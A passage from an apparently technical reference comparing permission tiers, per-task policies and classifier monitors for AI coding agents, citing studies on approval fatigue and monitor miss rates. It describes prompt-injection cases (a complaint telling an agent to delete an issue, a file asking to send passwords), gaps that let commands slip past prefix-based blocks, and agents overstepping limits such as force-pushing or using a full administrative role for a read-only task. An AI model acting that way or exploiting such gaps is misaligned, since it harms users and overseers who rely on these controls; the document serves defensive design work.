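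Assigning costs to tools can steer an agent only if the agent takes them into account. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* partly tested this on the benchmark with three standard and three overly powerful tools per scenario. The study added a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10 to each tool's description but enforced nothing. The labels reduced, by up to 19.3 percentage points, how often models used a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones. On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed use of a powerful tool until the standard ones had failed once.

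Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of scenarios that a model completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Even then, the model used a powerful tool or didn't finish in almost half the scenarios. The labels in this experiment were fixed, whereas the proposed prices change with what the agent already holds.

### When the permission set is wrong

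**A task's permissions can be too broad.** A request such as "get the build working again" could justify access to the code, the build configuration and the deployment settings. A policy can enforce those permissions perfectly and still allow far more than the repair needs. A call that made sense as the first step also may not make sense as the fiftieth, a problem Surapani and colleagues call authorization decay. Narrow limits on each tool also don't control what an agent can infer by combining the tools' results.

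**The set leaves out a needed tool.** The agent then stops, asks the user or looks for another way. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists broken functionality as a drawback of detailed access policies and notes that narrow scopes can complicate a workflow. Sharma and colleagues consider this the safer error, because a mistranslated request in PAuth will usually lead to an extra question. But if a coding agent keeps asking, the user is back to approving individual calls, and a developer in a hurry may grant much more than the missing permission. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that tests should measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

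**Manipulated text shapes the policy.** Writing the policy first protects it only if the request contains no hostile text. A developer may ask the agent to "fix the bug described in issue 4521", in which case the planner has to read a stranger's words to learn what the task is. PAuth has a similar weakness. If a request refers to an address in a file, the agent may look it up and insert it into the request text before the user signs. PAuth highlights the inserted value, but if an attacker has changed the file and the user doesn't notice, the attacker's address becomes part of the policy that every server correctly enforces.

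## How do existing designs divide tools into tiers?

Designers set tiers before the task arrives, so they can't base them on the user's request. Existing designs assign a tier to the agent's role, each tool, the session or the connection with an outside service. The same action can get very different tiers depending on which of these a design uses. Deploying the web shop, for example, falls in the middle of one scheme and near the top of another.

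### The agent's role

Rel(AI)Build is a system for companies that maintain many specialised agents. Each agent has a definition file with a prompt, a list of tools and other settings. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, describes how every definition gets one of five tiers, in rising order of privilege:

| Tier | Meant for | Files | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readonly` | Exploring and reviewing | Read and search | No |
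| `scribe` | Documentation and scan reports | Read anything, write in declared folders | No |
| `operations` | Git, builds and deployment | Read and write | Yes |
| `specialist` | Coding and analysis | Read and write | Yes |
| `orchestrator` | Coordinating the work | Unrestricted | Yes |

A scribe has no access to MCP tools, while an orchestrator does.

The tier limits which tools an agent's definition may list. If someone gives a documentation agent the scribe tier but also lists a shell, installation fails and the agent never reaches the harness.

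Scribes also have to stay within their declared folders. A documentation agent, for example, might be allowed to write only to `docs/`. The software first simplifies each path, so one that starts in `docs/` but climbs back up to the pricing code becomes the pricing code's actual path. It then rejects any path that still contains an upward step or doesn't begin with an allowed folder. In the published pseudocode, the check examines only the text of the path, so it wouldn't detect a link inside `docs/` that points to another folder. The check also applies only to scribes, so a specialist can write anywhere its tools allow.

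All five tiers share a blocklist of commands and file locations taken from past supply-chain attacks. Even an orchestrator may not download a script and run it in one step.

To test the tiers, Madatha planted 15 forbidden tools in agent definitions, and the system rejected all 15. Madatha stresses that this only shows the checks catch violations written to trigger them. The test didn't measure whether developers who use the tiers have fewer accidents.

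### The risk of each tool

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, label tools instead of agents. Their system, SafeHarness, has five levels of rising risk: `read_only`, `write`, `execute`, `network` and `destructive`. Before a tool runs, the harness makes three main checks:

- **The ceiling.** The tool's level must not exceed the highest level that the session currently allows.
- **The token.** The tool needs a signed permit, which expires after 600 seconds or 50 calls.
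- **The description.** The harness signs each tool's description when it registers the tool. If the description has changed since then, it blocks the call.

The ceiling on the agent's tools changes during the session. It starts at the highest level, so the agent can use every tool. When a second model flags a call as unsafe, the ceiling drops by one level and the agent loses its destructive tools. Further unsafe calls remove its network tools, then its execution tools, then its write tools. After five safe actions in a row, the ceiling rises by one level.

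This order gives less protection against data theft than against deletion. After one detected attack, the agent loses its destructive tools but keeps its network tools, which can send out private data. A single order also ties capabilities together, so an agent that needs to read documentation online but should leave the code alone can't get network access without also getting write and execution access.

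The tokens limit how long a hijacked agent can keep using a tool. In the published algorithm, the harness issues them only once, at the start. That works for short tests, but an agent that spends an hour on the one-cent bug would have no valid tokens after ten minutes.

Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of risky assignments for agents. They ran each task once without an attack and once under each of five kinds of attack, using simulated tools. These are the averages for DeepSeek-V3.2 without its reasoning mode:

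| Type of agent | Unsafe, no protection | Unsafe, safety prompt only | Unsafe, SafeHarness | Completed, no protection | Completed, SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 51.2% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 95.3% | 94.3% |
| Agent with a critic | 45.0% | 31.9% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 77.9% |
| Agent that stores learned skills | 62.0% | 54.2% | 39.2% | 95.3% | 95.1% |

SafeHarness had the lowest unsafe rate for all three types of agent, but these results provide little evidence about tiers because they cover the whole system, which also filters incoming text, has a model review suspicious calls, and restores an earlier state after an attack. A simple safety prompt also achieved much of the improvement. Under attack, the agent with a critic safely completed 62.3% of tasks with the prompt alone, compared with 59.4% with SafeHarness.

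The reported success rates for individual attacks seem to count every unsafe outcome during an attack, including those the agent would have produced anyway, because each equals the unsafe rate multiplied by the completion rate. Even with no attack, the unprotected single agent behaved unsafely in 47.7% of cases, probably because many of the tasks are dangerous in themselves. In the full benchmark, agents should refuse 63% of the tasks.

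Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also labels individual tools, but it ranks them by how much they can change. Roe-Meschke and Johnson, in *WriteGuard*, describe the system that Cloudflare built for its own MCP servers and now offers to some customers in a private beta:

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Read Only | Search issues, view a build's status |
| Minimal Impact | Add a reaction, mark a notification as read |
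| Contained Write | Add a comment, open a merge request |
| Critical | Merge code, deploy, delete records in bulk |

When an agent reads a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request), WriteGuard passes the call through unchanged. When the agent comments on one, WriteGuard adds a label that identifies the agent and records the call in a central log. This addresses Defra's warning that a service's own log attributes everything to the human user. When the agent tries to merge, WriteGuard blocks the call before the tool's code runs.

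Every tool has a tier and a separate on/off setting. Cloudflare blocked merging by turning the merge tool off, because merges there typically start a deployment. An administrator who labels a tool Critical therefore also has to check whether it is on.

The tiers also don't reflect every kind of harm. In the example configuration, sending an email is a Contained Write, the same tier as adding a comment. An email changes little inside the company, but it can leak a customer database. SafeHarness can label that danger because it has a separate level for network access.

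### The session

Developers who use Claude Code choose a permission mode for the whole session and can switch at any time. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands |
| Plan | Reading, and commands that a second model approves, if auto mode is available |
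| Auto | Everything, subject to checks by a second model |
| Don't ask | Only tools that someone approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

Most of these modes control when the agent needs consent, not which tools it can use. In manual mode, the agent can still deploy the web shop if the developer says yes. But "don't ask" mode refuses every tool that isn't on the list, and plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. A developer or administrator can also add deny rules, which block a tool in every mode, including the one that bypasses permissions.

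Modes don't always separate actions by severity. According to Anthropic, "accept edits" lets the agent delete files in the working folder without asking, because `rm` is among the common file commands the mode allows. SafeHarness would presumably treat deletion as destructive and put it at the highest level. Anthropic's choice makes sense for code under version control, where a developer can review the changes and restore a committed file. It is less suitable for a folder that holds the only copy of a file.

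Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has used auto mode by default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. In this mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to come from hostile text. It treats the working folder and the remote repositories configured when the session started as trusted, but not a remote the agent adds later. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace human review of sensitive operations.

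Mistral's coding agent, Vibe Code, has a similar set of choices. Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* describes four built-in profiles:

- `ask` requests approval before any tool runs.
- `accept-edits`, the default, approves file edits but asks about shell commands and other sensitive tools.
- `smart-approve` has a model assess each call that would need approval, and holds back the risky ones.
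- `auto-approve` lets everything run.

A Vibe profile can also change the prompt, the model and the available tools, so it is partly a role tier. Users can write their own profiles. Below the profile, each tool, including MCP tools, has its own setting of "always", "ask" or "never". Mistral recommends "ask" for any tool that interacts with an outside system, even in a session that accepts edits automatically.

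Claude Code's auto mode and Vibe's `smart-approve` combine the two approaches that this reference compares. The mode stays the same across tasks, but a second model judges each call partly by what the user asked for, much as a per-task restriction does. The same command could therefore run in one session but not in another in the same mode. In Vibe, a call that the model wrongly considers safe runs with the full access of the user's account.

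In unattended runs, nobody is there to approve tool calls, so both products by default deny any call that would need approval. A developer has to approve the necessary tools in advance or choose a more permissive mode.

The products also differ in what a repository can change. If a project's settings file sets Claude Code to bypass permissions, a terminal session starts in manual mode instead. If the file requests auto mode, Claude Code doesn't apply the request, but according to Anthropic it uses the built-in default instead of the user's own setting. In recent versions that default is auto mode, so a stranger's repository can still move a developer who chose manual mode into auto mode. Vibe first asks whether the user trusts the folder, and if the user agrees, the project's configuration can change tool permissions and add MCP servers. Mistral therefore advises users to review these files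 as they would code.

### The connection to a service

A service can also set the tier when an agent connects to it. Buildkite, which runs automated builds and tests, lets users choose read-only or full access when they authorize its remote MCP server. An agent with read-only access can look at builds and their logs to find out why a test failed, but it can't start a build or retry a job because the connection doesn't offer those tools. Full access adds those tools, within the user's existing permissions.

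Connections made before Buildkite introduced the choice keep the access they had. A user has to reconnect an agent to reduce its access, so a company can't assume its older agents are now read-only.

GitLab (2026) also separates reading from writing in version 19.4, but it offers agents the write tools and requires approval to use them. By default, an agent can read the log of a failed job without approval. A reviewer chosen by the team has to approve a write, merge or delete before the agent can carry it out.

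Tiers that sort tools by name can't separate actions that share a tool. GitLab's new MCP tools, which are still in beta, often combine several actions. One can either comment on a merge request or approve it, so a rule based on tool names has to treat a harmless comment like an approval. Another can dismiss a security vulnerability, confirm it or change its severity. Cloudflare can separate commenting from merging because its GitLab server has a different tool for each.

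### A small configuration in full

Claude Ops is a project that uses Claude Code to monitor servers and repair them. It isn't a coding agent in the narrow sense, but its configuration is short enough to examine in full. The project had moved its tier checks out of program code and into written instructions for the model. Claude Ops' *ADR-0023*, the record of a design decision, adds some firm checks back by passing two lists to Claude Code at the start of each run:

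| Tier | Allowed tools | Blocked commands |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Observe | Shell, file reading and search, web access, helper agents | Starting, stopping or removing containers; committing and pushing code; opening or merging pull requests; Ansible and Helm; sending notifications |
| 2: Safe repairs | The same, plus writing and editing files | Ansible and Helm; taking down a group of containers |
| 3: Full repairs | The same as tier 2 | Deleting from the root of the file system; clearing out unused Docker data; force-pushing |

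Docker is software that manages containers, the isolated packages in which services run. Ansible and Helm can change the configuration of many machines or services at once.

Tiers 2 and 3 have the same tools and differ only in which commands are blocked. Even tier 1 has a shell, which it needs for health checks. It has no file-writing tool but is supposed to write a handoff file for the next tier, so it presumably uses the shell for that.

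The printed lists also contain a gap. Tier 3 blocks three catastrophic commands that tier 2's list omits, and tier 1's list covers only one of them, because it blocks all pushing. Taken literally, the configuration lets the middle tier force-push when the highest tier can't. The servers still have some protection, because Claude Ops also forbids catastrophic operations in its instructions and restricts the container that the agent runs in. But allowlists, which Saltzer and Schroeder prefer, would prevent this kind of error.

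The rules match only the beginning of a command, which makes them both too strict and too lenient. Tier 1 can't list running containers with one of Docker's commands, because it starts with the same words as the command that removes them. The rules also can't check what the agent runs on another machine over a remote connection, or what it passes to a second shell. Claude Ops documents both limits and relies on the model's instructions in those cases.

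All three tiers include web access. The record classes it as read-only research, the same lenient label that AgenTRIM used. Even an agent on tier 1, the lowest, therefore has all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta: it reads server logs that may contain private data, reads web pages that a stranger may have written, and can make web requests.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Tier belongs to | Levels | Who sets it | What happens above the limit |
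|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rel(AI)Build (Madatha) | Agent definition | 5 | Author of the definition | Installation fails |
| SafeHarness (Lin and colleagues) | Tool, with a ceiling for the session | 5 | Harness, which moves the ceiling | Harness blocks the call |
| WriteGuard (Roe-Meschke and Johnson) | Tool | 4 | Server's owner | Server blocks tools that are off |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Session | 6 | User or administrator | User or second model decides, or the harness refuses |
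| Vibe Code (Mistral) | Session | 4 | User, within the administrator's limits | User decides, sometimes after a second model |
| Buildkite | Connection | 2 | User who authorizes it | Tool is unavailable |
| GitLab 19.4 | Type of action | 2 | Team | Call waits for a reviewer |
| Claude Ops | Agent run | 3 | Operator | Claude Code blocks the command |

If the mode is too narrow for the work, designs that prompt for approval can tire the user, as per-call approval does. Designs that block instead avoid this, but someone has to change the configuration whenever it blocks a legitimate job.

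### Six actions under two schemes

The role tiers of Rel(AI)Build and the risk levels of SafeHarness both have five steps. The table applies their definitions to six common programming actions, most of which neither paper classifies itself:

| Action | Lowest role tier that can do it | Risk level of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Search code | `readonly` | `read_only` |
| Edit a file | `scribe`, in a declared folder | `write` |
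| Run tests | `operations` | `execute` |
| Install a package | `operations` | `network` |
| Push a branch | `operations` | `network` |
| Deploy | `operations` | `network` or `destructive` |

The schemes don't differ on searching and editing. For other actions, the role tiers put four quite different ones in `operations` because it is the lowest tier with a shell. An agent that may run the web shop's tests therefore also has the tool it would need to deploy the shop. Running tests is a job for a `specialist`, but that tier has a shell too, so moving the agent up doesn't separate testing from deployment.

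It is also surprising that the role tiers rank a deployment agent below a coding agent, since a bad deployment can take the shop offline while a bad edit may only break a test. The order makes sense as a ranking of how much freedom each job requires, because coding is more open-ended than running a release, but not as a ranking of possible damage.

**Installing a package** is hard to place even on a scale of risk because it is `write`, `execute` and `network` at once. The agent downloads a stranger's code and writes it to disk, and the package may run its own setup script. It is safe to assign the action the highest of these levels, but then an agent limited to `execute` can run a failing test and see that a package is missing, yet can't install it.

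The effect of **pushing a branch** depends on what the company has connected to the repository. The branch may wait for review, or the push may start an automatic deployment, in which case pushing belongs in the same tier as deploying. Cloudflare turned off its merge tool for a similar reason. Whoever assigns the tier has to know what happens after the call, because the tool's name and description don't include that information.

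### Where does a shell belong?

The risk levels separate these actions only if each has its own tool. In many coding agents, running tests, installing packages, pushing code and deploying can all go through the same shell tool, so a design that assigns tiers by tool would put them all in the same tier.

If SafeHarness labels the shell `execute`, then after two detected attacks the ceiling removes the destructive and network tools but leaves a shell that can delete files and send data. If it labels the shell `destructive`, a single unsafe call leaves the agent unable to run tests. SafeHarness also scores the text of each command and blocks certain paths, so the label isn't its only protection. But Lin and colleagues didn't test agents that write and run arbitrary code, and they suggest such agents would need a sandbox.

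Existing designs deal with the shell in several other ways:

Rel(AI)Build withholds shell access from its two lowest tiers. The limit is clear, but an agent on those tiers can't run the tests after it edits a file.

**Some designs inspect each command.** Claude Ops blocks commands based on how they begin, and Vibe can allow or block them the same way. Vibe also asks for approval before a command reaches outside the working folder, but it checks only the paths written in the command, so it can miss a path built by a script that the command runs. Mistral therefore recommends keeping the shell on "ask" if it must stay inside the folder.

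**One design allows a single exact command.** Anthropic's example for automated test runs approves `npm test` and file reading in advance and refuses other calls that would need approval. This puts running tests in its own tier. The agent isn't allowed to edit files, so it can't easily change what `npm test` runs. Adding an editing tool removes that protection.

One setup Anthropic suggests combines manual mode with a sandbox that limits what the shell can reach and lets commands run without a permission prompt. The agent can then test each fix for the one-cent bug without interrupting the developer. The developer can add a rule that still requires approval for `git push`.

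## Why replace per-task restrictions with tiers?

On paper, per-task restrictions fit the work better than tiers do, because they aim to leave the agent with no excess authority. The argument for giving this up has three premises:

1. If people approve an agent's access as it works, they get so many requests that they stop reading them.
2. If software writes the policy during the task, hostile text can influence it.
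3. An organization can review, test and audit a few tiers in advance, but not policies that multiply with every task.

Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing tiers with per-task policies on the same programming tasks and measuring the harm, the interruptions and the finished work. There is good evidence that people approve requests without reading them and some evidence for the other two premises, but the conclusion that tiers are safer is an inference from those premises.

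### Do people read approval prompts?

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so these rates alone don't prove that users are inattentive.

A better test is to show people a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

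Fatigue explains only part of this result, since the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. They weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was about to make auto mode the default.

An independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents supports this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, external APIs or connected tools (36%), a group that would include most MCP servers. Even among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some actions without close review.

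Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general, but the results give little reason to expect warnings or training to fix the problem.

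Even a careful reader can't tell from some approval prompts what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever is in the script. User review failed in 105 of the study's 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do.

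### Does asking less often help?

If people see too many permission prompts, standing rules that reduce the number should make them more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a similar idea with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

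One group approved every action. In another, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the user. The remaining participants wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Time spent, including setup |
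|---|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model first, then user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User's standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Standing rules cut the number of prompts but gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that was prompted for every action. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because "never" rules removed some prompts that a cautious person would have refused. Still, there is no sign that people read prompts more carefully when they had fewer of them.

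The 16 "never" rules worked as intended and blocked 31 overreaching actions without asking anyone. This suggests that a tier should block what it doesn't include instead of asking someone to decide. An administrator might also be more willing than the participants were to write such rules, but Yan didn't test that, and the study involved neither tiers nor programming.

### A model that approves instead of the user

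Approval fatigue is a reason to stop asking people, but tiers aren't the only way to do that. Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three groups:

- **Reading and searching** run freely, as do commands covered by the user's narrow allow rules. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command.
- **Edits inside the project** also run freely, because the developer can review them through version control.
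- **Everything else**, including most shell commands and calls to MCP servers, goes to a model that acts as a classifier. It makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged.

When Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had approved the action. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history.

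Other tests give very different miss rates. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of those commands and missed 11%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that attacked the system for Anthropic, measured a miss rate of 12% before Anthropic made improvements and 7% afterwards. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an outside test in which the miss rate was as high as 81% and 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope. The classifier's reliability depends heavily on what the agent tries. Because these tests used different actions, their results can't be used to judge whether the classifier improved or got worse.

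### Can hostile text shape a task's policy?

In some designs, an attacker's instructions can reach the model that sets per-task restrictions. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Progent, a research system that writes an allowlist of tools and arguments for each task. A model revises that allowlist as tool results arrive, so it also reads any instructions an attacker has placed in those results.

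Hostile text in a request can compromise even a policy written before the task starts. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a classifier to predict the permissions a task needs from its description, and warns that it will grant too many if an attacker has tampered with the description.

Auto mode shows that software can make permission decisions during a task without reading hostile text. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to send its passwords to a web address "for validation", the classifier receives the attempt to send them but not the instruction. The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels job `abc123`, it may have found that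 ID in a query or made it up.

So the premise is too broad. A policy is vulnerable if whoever writes it reads untrusted text, and a design can avoid that even when the policy is set late. The advantage of a tier is that nothing in the task can change it, but an attacker who takes control of the agent can still use every tool in the tier.

### Are a few tiers easier to check?

A written tier allows the same calls every time, but a model-written policy may not. Ajar, a tool built by Sharma, Lin and colleagues, tests a defence by presenting it with calls that a task doesn't need and recording which ones it would allow. In one test, the agent has to update a rent payment to 1,200. A system called AC4A has a model write a policy once for the task. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a policy that allowed the correct amount and three wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote one that refused all four, so the agent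 couldn't have updated the payment. An auditor who reviewed one of these policies would have learned very little about the other.

People can also sort tools into fixed categories consistently. In a separate part of Yan's study, three people independently labelled 120 MCP tools by what each could do, and they agreed closely. When a model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, it changed its action labels for five of them, although it labelled ten clear ones the same way every time. An organization can decide the difficult cases once and record its decisions.

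The usual reply is that an organization can test the software that writes task policies instead of reviewing each policy. Noyan tested such software, requiring in advance that fewer than 10% of tasks lose a permission they needed and that precision (the share of granted permissions that were correct, averaged over permission types) be at least 0.90. No setting Noyan tried for either of the two main classifiers met both conditions. The test did expose the problem before anyone deployed the software, which supports the reply in one respect.

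Having only a few tiers doesn't guarantee that anyone checks them, as the force-pushing gap in Claude Ops' three short lists shows.

### How much does a tier leave open?

The most direct objection to tiers is that they grant excess authority on almost every task. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a common type of broad token, which gives it about 40 tools in every repository the user can access. Sixteen of those tools can make changes. Summarizing the open issues in one repository requires only two read-only tools.

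Noyan measured the difference between access by role and access by task at an invented company. The company has six departments and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. Each permission counts for one, two or three points depending on its risk, for a total of 31. Noyan then checked how much of that total different restrictions removed on 100 tasks:

| Restriction | Weighted access removed | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
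|---|---|---|
| Department role only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier only | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

On average, the role alone left an agent with more than 11 of the 15 permissions, and adding the classifier cut that to between two and three. But in about a fifth of the tasks, the classifier removed a permission the task needed, and the measure counts those removals as improvements too. The roles were also very broad. An engineering agent kept 26 of the 31 points, so this is closer to a test of one large tier per department than of carefully drawn levels such as "read only" and "edit and test".

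Noyan also questions why roles should apply to agents at all. Companies gave employees access by role because working out separate permissions for each task was too much trouble. That reason is weaker for agents, because their tasks arrive as text that software can read. This argument is flawed because an attacker may be able to write part of that text.

### The same tool can be safe or dangerous

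Another objection is that risk depends on the action more than on the agent or the tool. In Ajar's rent example, the agent must read a landlord's notice and change standing payment 7. The same notice contains an attacker's instruction to redirect payment 6 to the attacker's account. Both actions use the same tool, so a tier that lists tools by name can't distinguish them, just as it can't distinguish two `execute_sql` queries.

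Coding has similar cases. Pushing to a team's private repository may be routine, but pushing to a public one publishes the code. Anthropic describes an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. An agent in a tier that permits changes to access settings could set up the read-only access or use the administrative role. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues argue for authorizing each action when the agent attempts it rather than granting broad trust in advance.

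For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Practitioners' decisions about what to let an agent do depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where the agent was running. A tier can account for the environment and some of the risk, but not for whether an action fits the task.

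Per-task policies don't automatically solve this problem. A per-task list of tool names has the same weakness as a tier. Even Progent, which can restrict arguments, allowed all three wrong rent amounts. Most of the systems in the Ajar study check more than the tool's name, yet Sharma and colleagues found that the amount of unnecessary access they allowed varied widely.

### Developers drift towards the widest setting

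Tiers restrict little if everyone chooses the broadest one. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command.

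The type of task may have little influence on which tier a developer chooses. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they give agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while average differences between activities explained 2.1%. Most of the rest could reflect individual habits for particular activities or measurement error. But if these answers are a guide, a developer who picks a tier with broad access for documentation may well pick it for deployment too.

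This objection applies more strongly to tiers that developers choose themselves than to tiers that an administrator assigns. It also counts against per-call approval, since constant prompts are one reason people look for a way around them. A harness can make matters worse by treating repeated approvals as a request for wider access. Salerno and colleagues warn that such approvals may reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants.

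### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A team's agents have 30 tools and carry out 200 tasks a day, and each task needs 4 tools. A tier grants 12 tools, including the 4 that the task needs. Software can instead write a policy for each task that is meant to grant only those 4, but in 2% of tasks the policy wrongly refuses one of them.

| | No restriction | Tier | Task policies |
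|---|---|---|---|
| Tools granted | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Excess tools | 26 | 8 | 0 |
| Interruptions per day | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Policies to review | 0 | 1 | 200 per day |

The tier removes 18 of the 26 excess tools, or 69%, and someone has to review it only once. Task policies remove all 26 but interrupt four tasks a day. Reviewing the 200 policies at two minutes each would take six hours and 40 minutes, so nobody would read them all.

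This comparison depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is the 2% error rate for task policies, which is low compared with Noyan's results. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the classifier, 11% of tasks lost a needed permission, which would mean 22 interruptions a day. The 23% that Noyan measured for the role and classifier together would mean 46. The second assumption, that the tier causes no interruptions, is just as optimistic, because some tasks will need a tool that the tier leaves out. If that happens in more than 2% of tasks, the tier will interrupt the team more often than task policies with a 2% error rate would.

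Counting excess tools also doesn't show how dangerous they are. Ajar weights unnecessary calls by their possible harm, from 1 for something minor and reversible to 27 for something irreversible that affects other people or money. Suppose six of the tier's eight excess tools have a weight of 1 and two have a weight of 27, for a total of 6 × 1 + 2 × 27 = 60. Removing the two dangerous tools reduces the number of excess tools by a quarter but the weighted total by 90%, to 6. A tier can therefore remove most of the risk without closely matching the task, provided it leaves out the most dangerous tools.

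### The tier as a ceiling

Researchers have been moving from fixed grants to systems that narrow access for each task or action. Commercial products haven't adopted all of these ideas. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. But Claude Code's default, auto mode, does judge individual actions.

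An organization can use both approaches. An administrator sets a tier that limits what the agent may ever do, and a task policy then removes whatever the current job doesn't need. The agent gets only the tools that appear in both:

permissions for the task = tier ∩ task policy

In the worked example, the agent would have 4 of the tier's 12 tools. If hostile text caused the software to grant everything, the agent would still have only those 12. The administrator has to review one tier closely but can check just a sample of the task policies, because a mistake in a task policy can't give the agent tools outside the tier.

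This design resolves the objection about excess authority as long as the task policy works. It also limits how far hostile text can widen access and reduces what reviewers must check in advance. It doesn't prevent wrong refusals, so the four interruptions a day remain, and it can't distinguish a good payment from a bad one unless the task policy checks the tool call's arguments.

Noyan's experiment shows that the protection depends heavily on the task policy. Adding the role to the classifier increased the access removed from 84.2% to 84.4%, and the gain came entirely from removing permissions that two tasks needed. The role was useful only as a fallback, and it would give little protection even then. If an attacker bypassed the classifier completely, the role alone would leave about 72% of the weighted access open.

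Noyan also tried a third layer, which forbids risky combinations of permissions. In most departments, for example, an agent that can read the database may not also make web requests. Without the classifier, these rules reduced the remaining access of three departments by 11.5–13.6%, but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in a forbidden pair. They failed because the role included both and the rule removed one before the work began. Noyan therefore suggests enforcing these rules when the agent tries to use the second permission, but hasn't tested this.

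The combined design can also handle refusals according to which layer caused them. If the task policy omits a tool that the tier includes, the developer could restore it with one click. If the tier excludes the tool, the request could go to an administrator. A tired developer who approves everything could then expand the agent's access from the task policy's 4 tools to the tier's 12, but not to 30.

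Auto mode already has something similar. Its classifier evaluates most risky actions in context, but it is meant never to approve certain categories, such as sending code or secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. According to Anthropic, a user who still wants to take such an action has to run the command personally or switch to another mode. Users can therefore avoid the limit by switching modes, unless an administrator has locked the mode.

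## Where must a tier be enforced to hold?

Locking the mode settles which tier applies to an agent, but some piece of software still has to refuse the calls that the tier leaves out. Suppose the web shop's tier for bug fixing includes the issue tracker's `read_issue` and `search_issues` tools but leaves out `delete_issue`. A customer's complaint contains a line telling the agent to delete the issue after reading it. Six places could stop the deletion:

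| Place | Information available there | Works even if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The whole conversation | The harness has no rule about deletion | The model follows the complaint |
| Check when someone installs the agent | The agent's tier and declared tools | Hostile text later persuades the model | The harness ignores the declared tools |
| List of tools that the model receives | The agent's tier and the tools' names | The model would have followed the complaint | The model or another program names the tool anyway |
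| Harness rule at the call | The tool's name and arguments, and the session's mode | The model tries to call the tool | The agent contacts the tracker through its shell |
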